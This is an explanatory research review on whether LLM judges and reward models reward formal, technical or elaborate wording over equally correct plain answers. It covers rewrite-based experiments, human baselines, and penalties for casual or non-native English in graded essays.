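# Do language-model judges reward formal and sophisticated wording over equally correct plain answers?

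## What LLM judges do, and when a preference for formal wording is a bias

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now grade text as well as write it. Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers use one model, called an LLM judge, to mark another model's answers, and developers use the marks in training. Much of the research on LLM judges examines whether their marks depend on things other than the quality of an answer. One possible influence is *register*, the level of language a writer chooses for a situation, from casual through plain to formal or technical. Suppose two answers make the same claims with the same support, but one uses more formal or sophisticated wording than readers need. The question is whether an LLM judge gives that answer the higher mark.

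*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. One begins "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure", and the other begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation". Hemodynamic homeostasis is, roughly, steady blood flow and pressure, and systolic and diastolic are the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading. A reader who knows these terms learns almost nothing more from the second sentence than from the first, and other readers learn much less.

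### Three ways to grade

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the basic operation as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the text to grade, C is the context (mostly the prompt, with its instructions and criteria), ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model and E is whatever evaluation comes out. There is no separate grading machinery. The model continues a text, and the continuation happens to be a grade, which is why small changes to the prompt can change the verdict.

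In scoring, the judge sees one answer and returns a number, commonly on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, though some prompts allow a tie and some separate "both good" from "both bad". Gu and colleagues report that pairwise verdicts agree with human judgments more than scores do. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, report that context easily sways a score given without a reference answer. But a pairwise judge sees the plain and technical wording side by side, which probably makes the difference harder to ignore.

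A reward model works differently. Developers train it on pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one, until it can turn any question Q and answer R into a single number, s = W(Q, R). The usual way to read these numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

P(R₁ beats R₂) = σ(s₁ − s₂), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes LLM judges, which take their criteria from the prompt, from reward models, which take theirs from training data and usually offer no explanation. A developer can therefore at least tell an LLM judge to ignore style, which isn't possible with a reward model. Where the difference doesn't matter, this report uses "preference model" for both. "Prefers" means only that the model picks one version or scores it higher.

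*BabelJudge* (2026) lists several uses for LLM judges' verdicts, including benchmarks, the collection of preference data, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and quality checks on live products. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) adds proposals to use judges for scientific peer review, student assignments, content moderation and job applications. In training, a model learns to produce answers that the judge favours. The pairwise method in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for instance, rewards each answer by its average win rate against the model's other answers to the same prompt. A small but steady preference for wording like "hemodynamic homeostasis" would do limited harm in a one-off ranking, but as a training reward it would push the new model towards writing that way every time.

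### What "sophisticated" runs together

People call a sentence sophisticated because of several features, and a writer can increase each one separately. Each version below increases one feature of the plain sentence and changes the others as little as English allows.

| Feature raised | The exercise claim |
|---|---|
| None (plain) | Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure. |
| Formality | Physical activity assists in the maintenance of healthy blood pressure. |
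| Technical vocabulary | Exercise helps maintain normotension. |
| Rare words | Exercise conduces to healthful blood pressure. |
| Complex sentences | What exercise does, for those who take it, is help maintain a blood pressure that is healthy. |
| Ornament | Exercise stands as the tireless guardian of healthy blood pressure. |

Linguists measure some of these separately. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) describes lexical sophistication, one version of which is the share of words not on a list of common ones. It treats syntactic complexity separately, with 14 indicators that include the number of clauses per sentence. The "hemodynamic" sentence is full of uncommon words but has only one clause, so an experiment built on sentences like it can show a preference for jargon but not for long, nested sentences. *Elaborate wording* is the umbrella term for language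 more formal, technical or ornate than the task needs. Because the definition depends on the task, "systolic" isn't elaborate in a note to a cardiologist.

Formal wording also tends to come with features that aren't part of register, most obviously length. Bharadwaj and colleagues aim for jargon pairs of roughly equal length, but in their printed example the full answer still grows from nine words to fifteen. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Each judge's score was the share of pairs where the longer answer won minus the share where the shorter one won. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter answers, at −0.12. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the values may well have changed, but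 the problem for experimenters remains. If the elaborate version is also longer, some judges will appear to like elaborate wording more than they do, and others less.

Formatting can also sway LLM judges. Soumik compared identical content in markdown (the headings, bullets and bold type of a typical chatbot answer) and in plain prose, and four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, by +0.40 to +0.76. Soumik calls this "style bias", but the result is about layout and isn't evidence of a bias towards formal vocabulary.

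A sentence can also be confident without being formal, as in "Exercise definitely helps." *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote research papers to change how certain they sounded while keeping the science the same. It found that LLM reviewers favoured the more confident versions, often by enough to change the decision between accept and reject.

A preference for cited authorities is harder to classify as a bias. *BiasScope* (2026) counts even bare phrases such as "studies show" as a source of authority bias, and Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a book reference and attach it to the weaker of two answers. Unlike an invented reference, which adds nothing to an answer, a real one supports the answer's claims. A rewrite that adds a real source therefore changes the answer's *substance* (what it claims and how well it supports those claims) as well as its wording.

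The last of these related biases is self-preference, a judge's liking for its own output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines it as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model. According to earlier work reviewed in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the preference may extend to any text to which the judge assigns a high probability. This can confound experiments on register, because a language model often writes the elaborate version and a person may have written the plain one. The judge could then be rewarding familiar, machine-written prose rather than formal wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce the problem by having a model write the jargon version and then rewrite it back into plain language, so that a model has written both versions.

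### The register effect

With those distinctions in place the quantity of interest is easy to write down. Let J be the judge's verdict on an answer. Then

register effect = J(elaborate version) − J(plain version), with substance fixed.

If a judge gives the plain exercise sentence 7 out of 10 and the technical one 8, the effect is +1 point. For a reward model, the effect is the elaborate version's reward score minus the plain version's. A pairwise judge gives no separate scores, so the effect is the share of pairs the elaborate version wins minus the share it loses, counting both orders of presentation. Many papers instead report the *skew rate*, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the tested feature. Without ties, a skew rate of 50% means no effect, and 70% means an effect of +0.40.

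Skew rates don't measure how strongly a judge prefers one version. A reward model that scored the jargon version 0.01 higher in every pair would have a skew rate of 100%, although the Bradley–Terry formula turns that lead into only a 50.25% chance of winning. Raw scores show the margin, but they are hard to compare between judges, since a one-point gap means less from a judge that uses the whole scale than from one that gives nearly everything a 7. *Style over Substance?* warns against comparing LLM reviewers' scores without calibration because their averages and spreads differed so much.

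Keeping the substance fixed is difficult. Experimenters use a *content-preserving rewrite*, a new version meant to change only the wording, but the exercise pair shows how easily the meaning changes too. The technical sentence omits the word "healthy", and "homeostasis" doesn't replace it, because homeostasis means stability and blood pressure can be stable and too high. The sentence also adds a hint of mechanism ("through systolic/diastolic regulation") that a generous grader might credit as extra detail. Any difference in the pair's scores therefore combines the effect of register with the effect of these small changes in content.

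### Three standards for calling it a bias

Calling a measured register effect a bias requires a standard for how large the effect should have been, and researchers have used at least three such standards.

Under the *rubric standard*, the grading criteria leave style out, so formal wording should have no effect on the verdict. Ye and colleagues formalise a version of this by changing the answer without touching its correctness, running the judge again, and treating any change of verdict as bias. This test is cheap because it needs no human readers, but it works only if the rubric leaves style out, and many rubrics don't. One of the rubrics Soumik tested has clarity among its five criteria. For a lay reader, the "hemodynamic" sentence ought to lose marks on clarity, so a judge that scored it the same as the plain version would be making a mistake. The standard is also hard to apply to reward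 models because they have no written rubric to check against.

Under the *human standard*, a judge's preference is a bias if people don't share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues collect three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, and hold that a model's skew rate should be close to the *human baseline*, the rate at which human readers prefer the same version. They also report a *miscalibration rate*, the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. This rate can be high even when the skew rates match. If people prefer the jargon in 50 pairs out of 100, and the model prefers it only in the other 50, the miscalibration rate is 100%. On jargon, the reward models they tested disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Soumik applies the same standard to markdown. Two annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on 30 pairs, and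 four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs the 57% is rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between it and 97%.

A judge fails the *reader standard* if it favours the version that leaves the intended readers worse off, whatever anyone says they prefer. The standard draws on the international definition of plain language, quoted in the Government of Canada's *The ISO plain language standard*: wording, structure and design so clear that the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. In the randomised trial reported in *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, patients scored 95% on understanding their health records when the abbreviations were spelled out, and 62% when they were not.

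The three standards can disagree about the same verdict. For *Persuading Judges* (2010), Flammer sent 800 American judges two versions of a legal brief making essentially the same argument and asked which was more persuasive; the State Bar of Michigan counts 292 replies. About a third of the judges who compared traditional legalese with plain English preferred the legalese. Suppose an LLM judge also picks legalese a third of the time. By the human standard, its skew rate is exactly right because it matches the judges' rate. If its rubric says to grade the legal argument alone, every comparison should be a tie, so picking either version is an error. By the reader standard, the right verdict depends on who will hear the case, since a lawyer may do better with legalese before a judge who prefers it. One federal appellate judge expressed two of these views, telling Flammer that "the outcome depends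 on the merits, entirely" and then that the informal sample's arguments were easier to sell.

For a patient leaflet, matching human preferences and serving the reader can be different standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), as amended, requires the leaflet in a medicine packet to be "clear and understandable, enabling the users to act appropriately". Suppose a drug company has an LLM judge choose between drafts, and hires doctors to provide the human baseline. If the doctors prefer a technical draft that patients can't follow, an LLM judge that also prefers it matches the baseline but picks a leaflet that doesn't meet the legal requirement. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that fluency, formatting or a confident tone can pull even expert preferences away from the clinical criteria they are supposed to reflect. But experts don't always prefer the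 more technical text. In *MedReadCtrl*, an evaluation by Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025), experts preferred text from a system tuned to the reader's school grade over GPT-4's by 71.7% to 23.3%, and most clearly at low reading levels.

For text with a known audience, the reader standard seems the right one, though it takes the most work because it requires testing readers. A paper that reports "bias" without saying which standard it used has shown only that register affects the judge's scores.

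### Rewarding the elaborate and marking down the casual

"LLM judges favour formal language" can mean two things. A judge might add marks for elaborate wording, or it might take marks away for casual wording ("Working out's great for keeping your blood pressure OK"). Both produce a gap between the ends of the scale, and only a plain version in the middle tells them apart:

J(elaborate) − J(casual) = [J(elaborate) − J(plain)] + [J(plain) − J(casual)]

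Suppose one judge scores the casual, plain and elaborate sentences 6, 8 and 8, and another scores them 6, 6 and 8. Both put the elaborate sentence two points above the casual one. But the first judge marks down only the casual student, while the second gives the plain student the same low score and rewards words like "homeostasis". A third judge might give 6, 8 and 7, penalising any departure from plain wording, and a study that compared only the casual and elaborate sentences would count that as a preference for formality too. Flammer's survey leaves out one of the comparisons needed to tell these patterns apart. Half the judges compared legalese with plain English and the other half compared legalese with an informal version, but none compared the informal version with plain English.

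The midpoint needs a careful definition. *Clear, easy, plain, and simple as keywords for text simplification* sorts definitions of plain language into readability formulas, rules about wording, and outcomes for the reader. A formula that counts words per sentence doesn't distinguish casual from plain wording, since slang is often short. Rules work better, because the plain-English guidance Flammer follows calls for familiar words and short, direct sentences and expressly excludes slang. Only the outcome definition takes the audience into account, so it best fits the sense of *plain wording* needed here, which is standard, correct language with no more technicality or ornament than the reader needs. The midpoint is easy to choose for a question about exercise from the general public, but much harder for a physiology exam, where some of the technical terms may be part of what the student has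 to know.

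## Experiments that rewrite an answer in more technical language

The most direct way to measure a register effect is to ask a language model to make an answer more technical and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Both versions then start from the same content, unlike answers by two different writers. But a model asked to add jargon usually makes other changes too. It may correct typos, fill in details or change the length, and the judge may be reacting to those changes.

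In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to make a set of texts more complex. In an extreme case, the original text was the single word "Drama", and GPT-4o returned a sentence beginning "Drama, in its myriad forms and multifaceted expressions". The difference between the two texts' scores shows very little about the effect of wording, because only the rewrite has any content.

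### Rewriting the rewrite

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, deals with this by rewriting twice. To measure how elaborate wording affects a reward model, an experimenter would:

1. take a plain answer;
2. ask a language model to rewrite it in elaborate wording;
3. ask the same model to rewrite the elaborate version in plain wording;
4. subtract the score of the new plain version from the score of the elaborate one, and average over many answers.

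RATE compares the two rewrites with each other and leaves out the original answer. A text about a woman named Kamures Kadın shows why. In the original she "married" an Ottoman prince, in GPT-4o's complex version she enters "into matrimony" with him, and the version rewritten back returns to "married". A reward model called ArmoRM scored the three texts 0.172, 0.194 and 0.183. Comparing the complex version with the original would put the effect of complex wording at 0.022. But the version rewritten back also scores 0.011 higher than the original, and complex wording can't be the reason. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.194 − 0.183 = 0.011, half the first estimate.

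The algebra is short. Suppose the reward s splits into two parts. One part, f, depends on the register w and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, z. The other, g, depends on whatever the rewriter changes by accident, e:

s = f(w, z) + g(e)

The elaborate version has accidental features e₁ and the new plain version has e₂, so the difference between their scores is

[f(elaborate, z) − f(plain, z)] + [g(e₁) − g(e₂)].

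The first bracket is the register effect. The second averages to zero if the accidental changes follow the same pattern in both directions, for example if the rewriter always fixes typos. If the experimenter had kept the original answer, with features e₀, the second bracket would be g(e₁) − g(e₀), which need not average to zero.

To check the method against a known answer, Reber and colleagues tested whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o corrects typos even when not asked to, so the first rewrite of these reviews changed the first letter and also fixed the spelling. In one case the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and a single-rewrite comparison would attribute the original's lower score to the vowel. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6,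 so RATE estimated the effect as zero. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words grew, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

The correction also changes the results on real data. For several reward models, Reber and colleagues compared RATE's estimates with the gap between the average scores of complex and simple answers. The gap suggested much larger effects of complexity. Naturally occurring complex answers tend to differ from simple ones in other ways too, and the gap between the averages reflects all of those differences.

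The accidental changes cancel only if two conditions hold, and jargon could break either. First, the changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If a model adds detail when it makes a text technical and drops detail when it makes a text plain, the technical version in every pair will have more detail. Second, the reward must be additive, as in the formula, so that an accidental change affects it by the same amount in both registers. An added definition probably doesn't, since it helps a reader of "normotension" far more than a reader of "healthy blood pressure".

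A related problem is that rewriting can lose information. When GPT-4o was told to make an answer about treatments for anxiety less helpful, it produced "There are pills and talking." When told to make that helpful again, it asked for more details, since it could hardly have restored content that the first rewrite had removed. The score fell from 0.047 to 0.040 between the first rewrite and the second, so RATE would count this text as slight evidence that the reward model penalizes helpfulness.

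Even when both conditions hold, the errors cancel only in the average score. In any one pair, either the elaborate or the plain version may happen to have the better example. A study that counts wins instead of averaging scores keeps this random noise, which pulls the win rate towards 50%.

### The jargon test

Bharadwaj and colleagues build their pairs with RATE and then count how often each rewrite wins. They drew 100 one-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. GPT-4o wrote the answers and both rewrites. Four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored both rewrites. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the two side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie.

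Three human readers faced the same choice for each pair. They were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a site that supplies paid participants for studies. Each could judge at most three pairs and had to justify every choice in writing. A clear majority chose one version in 91 of the 100 jargon pairs.

The skew and miscalibration rates summarise the outcome. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the jargon version and 0 if it doesn't, and let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

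skew rate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

and the human baseline is (1/N) Σ hᵢ.

In an invented example with ten pairs, a judge picks the jargon version seven times, people pick it three times, and both pick it in two of the pairs.

| | People pick jargon | People pick plain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks jargon | 2 | 5 |
| Judge picks plain | 1 | 2 |

The skew rate is 70%, the human baseline is 30%, and the miscalibration rate is 60%, because the judge and the people differ in 5 + 1 = 6 of the 10 pairs. The 60% is less informative than it looks, since a judge that ignored the answers and picked jargon at random 70% of the time would differ from these people in 58% of pairs on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

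In the real data, the reward models picked the jargon version 47.5% of the time on average, while human readers picked it 20.9% of the time (19 of 91 pairs). The reward models therefore slightly favored the plain version, with a register effect of about −0.05, compared with about −0.58 for the readers. The paper's headline figure, a preference for the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases, covers all five features the paper tests, so it doesn't describe jargon alone.

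Whether this is a bias depends on the standard. If style should make no difference, an effect of −0.05 is close to ideal. Bharadwaj and colleagues use human preferences as the standard, and by that measure the reward models favour jargon by 27 percentage points more than they should. People dislike jargon, but the reward models barely penalise it. A new model trained on these rewards would learn no strong preference for jargon, but little would discourage it from using jargon either.

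A skew rate near 50% could mean that a reward model barely reacts to jargon, so leftover rewriting errors decide each pair. It could also mean that the model scores jargon much higher in some answers and much lower in others. The miscalibration rate, which is above 50%, doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the models' choices had little relation to the readers'. Picking the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would have produced disagreement with the human majority in about 49% of pairs.

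These numbers are for the reward models, not the LLM judges. The three LLM judges disagreed with people most over length and vagueness. They favored the exaggerated version more than people did, most clearly when it was vague or flattering. The judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The discussion of the judges' results doesn't single out jargon.

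The results from the four reward models are also not fully independent, since all four models learned from the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues then look for the cause of the preferences in that data and retrain the models to reduce them.

### What else the jargon prompt changes

To test length, Bharadwaj and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else, but their jargon prompts omit that last restriction. In one jargon prompt they request terminology that will "better resonate with a technically proficient audience", and in the other they request language "that a non-expert audience can easily understand". The two versions of an answer therefore differ in intended reader as well as vocabulary.

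A good writer changes more than vocabulary for a new reader. For experts, they would skip the basics and perhaps mention a mechanism, and for everyone else they would explain more and leave the mechanism out. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so RATE's errors don't cancel. The second half of the paper's exercise example shows the problem again. Where the plain answer mentions "body weight", the jargon answer has "adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". BMI is weight relative to height, but adipocyte lipolysis is the breakdown of fat in fat cells, which the plain answer never mentions. A judge could reasonably give credit for the extra mechanism. If many jargon versions gained content like this, the reward models' preference for the wording alone is lower than 47.5%, but it is higher if the plain versions gained helpful explanations instead.

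The change of audience also affects the human baseline. Prolific readers mostly resemble the non-experts for whom GPT-4o wrote the plain version, so it isn't surprising that they preferred it. Neither they nor the LLM judges knew who had asked the question. If the instructions had specified a physician, the 20.9% baseline might have been far too low. It seems reasonable for answers to the general public, which most Chatbot Arena questions call for.

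Later work on reward models offers two partial remedies. *DynaCF* (2026) uses only valid rewrites, which preserve the task-relevant content while neutralising surface features such as tone or verbosity. When an answer has no valid rewrite, the method sets the model's sensitivity to zero. This default is sensible in training but awkward in measurement, because a zero can mean either that the model did not react to a rewrite or that there was no valid rewrite to test.

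*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a suspected preference by adding the feature to the lower-scoring of two answers, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. When GPT-4o proposed explanations for one reward model's choices, 46% passed the adding test but only 36% passed both, so about a fifth of the features that raised a score when added didn't lower it when removed. The jargon experiment started only from GPT-4o's ordinary answers. Simplifying technical answers as well would show whether its result holds in both directions. Reber and colleagues estimate the effect in each direction separately for the same reason, and find that the two can differ substantially.

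### How much three readers can establish

The readers often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 77.3% agreement on jargon, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. This means the readers were unanimous on 29 of the 91 pairs and split on the other 62.

If each of the three readers independently had a 30% chance of choosing jargon on every pair, whatever the answers were like, jargon would win a majority in about 22% of pairs, ignoring ties, and the readers would be unanimous in about 37%. The actual figures were 21% and 32%. The votes look much like those of people who share a general dislike of jargon but have no shared view about which answers it harms.

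The evidence that readers generally dislike jargon is strong. Majorities chose jargon in 19 of the 91 pairs, which gives a 95% range of roughly 14% to 30%, well below the reward models' 47.5%. The size of the gap is less certain, because taking a majority exaggerates a lopsided preference. In the simple model, readers who individually choose jargon 30% of the time produce majorities for it only 22% of the time. Measured against individual readers, the gap would be closer to 18 points than 27.

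The skew rate, compared with the human baseline, is better evidence about jargon than the miscalibration rate. If the simple model is about right, a second panel of three readers would disagree with the first on about a third of the pairs, so a reward model's miscalibration rate of over 50% should be compared with that third, not zero. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, distinguish a *judgment bias*, which is a systematic response to something irrelevant to the task, from a *judgment error*, which is a failure to recognise the better answer. The miscalibration rate includes both, along with the readers' own noise.

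Having more readers judge each pair would settle much of this. Ten readers on each of 100 pairs would show whether people agree on when jargon helps, and at a dollar per submission this would cost at most $1,000.

### Newer judges and subtler rewrites

Developers have since replaced all three LLM judges in the jargon test, GPT-4o from 2024 and two models from early 2025. The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models have weaker biases. *BiasScope*, which searches for judges' biases automatically, found 48 in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 in the 7-billion version and 19 in the 14-billion version. But the biases found in the 14-billion version raised its error rate by an average of 10.1 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the smallest model, partly because the smallest model was already close to guessing and had less accuracy to lose. All three Qwen models are small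 by current standards, so the trend may not extend to frontier models.

Few newer tests vary register alone. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) treats formality and technicality as separate scales, running from "casual" to "highly formal" and from "layman" to "highly specialized". But it also varies conciseness, objectivity and structure, and requires any two style profiles for a question to differ by at least eight steps in total. Each scale has five levels, so two profiles can differ by at most four steps on any one scale. Every pair must therefore differ on at least two scales, and no comparison can isolate formality. Zhou and colleagues come close to testing jargon with a feature they call concreteness, but it covers numerical values and specific details as well as complex terms.

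Two tests from 2026 address the question more directly, and both found small effects or none. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) took 545 short answers from a test of students' personal and professional skills. One question on the test asks how two friends who disagree over a schedule could have led their group project better. GPT-5 mini rewrote each answer at six reading levels, expressed as US school grades and computed from words per sentence and syllables per word. To score an answer, GPT-5-series models check it for relevant behaviours, such as ways of resolving a conflict, and a regression trained on human ratings converts the results into a score from 1 to 5.

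| Reading level (school grade) | Mean words | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42.3 | 2.89 |
| 4.7 | 47.1 | 3.00 |
| 6.5 | 48.9 | 3.05 |
| 7.6 | 48.2 | 3.10 |
| 8.6 | 47.7 | 3.08 |
| 10.5 (students' originals) | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| 13.2 | 48.9 | 3.22 |

Compared with the originals, the simplest versions lost 0.19 standard deviations and the most complex gained 0.10. Walsh and Ivan, who work for the company that runs the test, conclude that vocabulary and sentence structure have very little or no influence on scores. That conclusion is fair for any two neighbouring levels, but scores rise at nearly every step and span a third of a point on a five-point scale. The simplest answers are also the shortest, so some of their loss may come from missing content. Length can't explain the gain at grade 13.2, where the answers are shorter than the originals and their sentences are no longer than the students'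 sentences. Their words average 1.8 syllables, compared with 1.5 in the originals. GPT-5 mini's other changes could still account for the gain, because the comparison is with the students' own text rather than a second rewrite.

The scoring system may also be unusually resistant to style. Its language models identify behaviours and a regression sets the weight of each one, so a general impression of polish has no obvious way to affect the score. An LLM judge that is simply asked "which response is better?" lacks this protection.

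The other near-null result comes from *Style over Substance?*, which tested vocabulary and syntax separately from confidence. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 machine-learning papers in two styles. One used the wider vocabulary and more varied sentences that linguists associate with native English writers, and the other used the narrower range they associate with non-native writers. Both versions had to be grammatical and publishable. Six LLM reviewers then rated each version from 1 to 10.

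The share of papers where the richer version won, minus the share where it lost, ranged from −0.02 to +0.05, and none of these differences was statistically significant. With this many papers, the test would probably have detected a difference much above 0.1. The reviewers included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so this is also the best evidence on more recent models.

To check whether their test could have found an effect, the researchers told the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style on 126 of the papers. GPT-5.5 then preferred the richer version 6.8 times as often as the plainer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 3 also showed clear preferences. These four models can evidently detect the difference but mostly leave it out of their ratings without that instruction. Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 showed no significant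 preference even when told to weigh style, so their null results are much weaker evidence that they disregard style.

The richer rewrites also need to be compared with the plainer ones, not just with the originals. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers an average score of 5.29 and both rewritten versions about 4.7. A study that compared only the originals and the richer rewrites would have reported a 0.6-point penalty for rich vocabulary, even though the plainer rewrites lost just as much.

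Style did affect the scores for clarity, one of the more specific criteria. Four of the six reviewers scored the richer version higher on clarity significantly more often than the reverse, by ratios of 1.3 to 2.1. Advice on plain language would suggest the opposite result, although academic readers may find varied prose easier to follow. The overall ratings didn't show the same pattern.

However, the two styles differed only modestly. For example, the richer version replaces "is challenging" in the original passage with "is no straightforward matter", while the plainer one uses "is difficult". On the Gunning fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a text requires, the richer version averaged 17.4 and the plainer one 16.8. Both kept the papers' technical terms, so the result covers general vocabulary and sentence structure but not jargon.

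## Experiments that rewrite student answers in casual or non-native English

A judge that gives no bonus for elaborate wording might still take marks off for casual wording. Students often use slang or phrasing that shows English is not their first language. The complexity experiments provide little evidence of how a judge treats either.

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote a correct answer in standard academic English to each of 60 questions: 20 in mathematics, 20 Python programming tasks and 20 argumentative essays on social topics. They then wrote three altered versions of each answer. One had spelling and grammar mistakes. Another was casual, so that a line of algebra became "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". The third imitated a non-native speaker, with phrases like "2x is becoming 8". Two models with downloadable weights, Meta's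 Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the originals and the altered versions from 1 to 10. The prompt forbade penalties for grammar, spelling, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

Both models marked the essays down anyway. These are the average losses compared with the originals:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Casual wording | 1.90 | 1.20 |
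| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The losses also varied little from essay to essay. Jadhav and colleagues report an effect size of 4.25 for Llama's treatment of casual essays, meaning the average loss was 4.25 times the standard deviation of the losses. Since the grades are whole numbers, only a few sets of 20 losses fit those figures, and in all of them at least 16 casual essays lost exactly two points. By the same arithmetic, Qwen took exactly one point off 18 of the 20 non-native essays and nothing off the other two. Llama took a point off 12 of the essays with grammar errors, and Qwen took a point off 6.

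The penalties almost disappeared in mathematics and programming. Across the 12 combinations of model, subject and rewrite in these subjects, the only statistically significant penalty was a loss of 0.40 points when Qwen graded mathematics answers in non-native English. Llama took an average of 0.35 points off casual mathematics answers, but the losses varied so much from answer to answer that the average could easily be due to chance.

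### What the essay penalty does and doesn't establish

Twenty essays is a small sample, but the losses are too consistent to be plausibly due to chance. The bigger problem is that all 20 came from the same research team. The team's casual style is close to text messaging, and few students would hand in an essay written that way. Judges might penalize a milder version, with contractions and a few colloquial phrases, much less.

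The mathematics result is weak evidence that a model can disregard wording. Both models gave most mathematics answers a 9 or 10, which left little room for a bias to show, and their marks had no correlation with the scores the researchers had assigned (0.00 for Llama and −0.04 for Qwen). Programming is better evidence, because the correlation there was about 0.48 and the penalties were still close to zero.

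Some of the essays may also have gotten worse. An argumentative essay depends on words like "although" and "therefore", and on qualifications that a casual rewrite can easily lose, whereas slang around code doesn't affect whether the code runs. The consistency of the score drops is somewhat at odds with this explanation, since a careless rewrite would presumably damage some arguments more than others. But the drops might be consistent only because Llama gives most competent essays one grade and most casual ones another.

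The researchers scored each question once and had no human marks for the rewrites, so we can't tell whether a teacher would also have taken a point off the casual essays. This doesn't matter by the rubric standard, because the prompt excluded style and any loss caused by style is therefore an error. By the human standard, only the part of the 1.90 points that teachers wouldn't have deducted counts as bias.

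Jadhav and colleagues conclude that telling a model to ignore style isn't enough to prevent bias. That seems right for these two models and these essays. But they didn't grade the same answers without the instruction, so it may still have reduced the penalty.

Both models date from 2024, and a newer system did much better, at least on spelling. Walsh and Ivan, who used GPT-5 mini to change the reading level of short answers, also replaced, deleted or inserted random characters. With 30% of the characters altered, scores fell by only 0.11 standard deviations, although a human reader could barely make out the text. Large losses began at 40%, with a drop of 0.70 standard deviations. The improvement could come from the newer models or from the system's focus on specific behaviours.

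The essay experiment measures a penalty for casual wording. In the terms used earlier, it estimates J(plain) − J(casual), the lower of the two steps between casual and elaborate. None of the versions is more elaborate than the original, so the experiment can't show whether Llama or Qwen would have given extra marks for words like "homeostasis". However, standard academic English may already be slightly more formal than some of the questions require. If so, a little of the measured gap reflects the step from plain to elaborate.

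### Second-language writing with and without mistakes

The non-native essays contained misused articles and prepositions as well as unusual phrasing, so either the errors or the phrasing could explain their losses. *Style over Substance?* avoids this problem because its non-native versions of research papers had a narrower vocabulary but no grammar mistakes. The LLM reviewers showed no significant preference, either among papers the conference had accepted or among those it had rejected.

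In their written comments, the reviewers praised the presentation of native-style versions slightly more often, by 3 percentage points, and criticised it slightly less often, but these comments had almost no relation to the overall ratings. In 12 further comparisons, the researchers also changed how confident the papers sounded, and only one result suggested a preference. When both versions sounded confident, GPT-5.5 scored the native-style one higher 13% of the time and lower 4% of the time. With 12 comparisons, there is nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong even if no preference exists.

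The two experiments suggest that judges lower scores for non-standard grammar but not for a limited vocabulary. This is uncertain because the experiments also used different models and very different texts. A research paper has many pages of methods and results to grade, while a short essay has much less to grade besides its prose.

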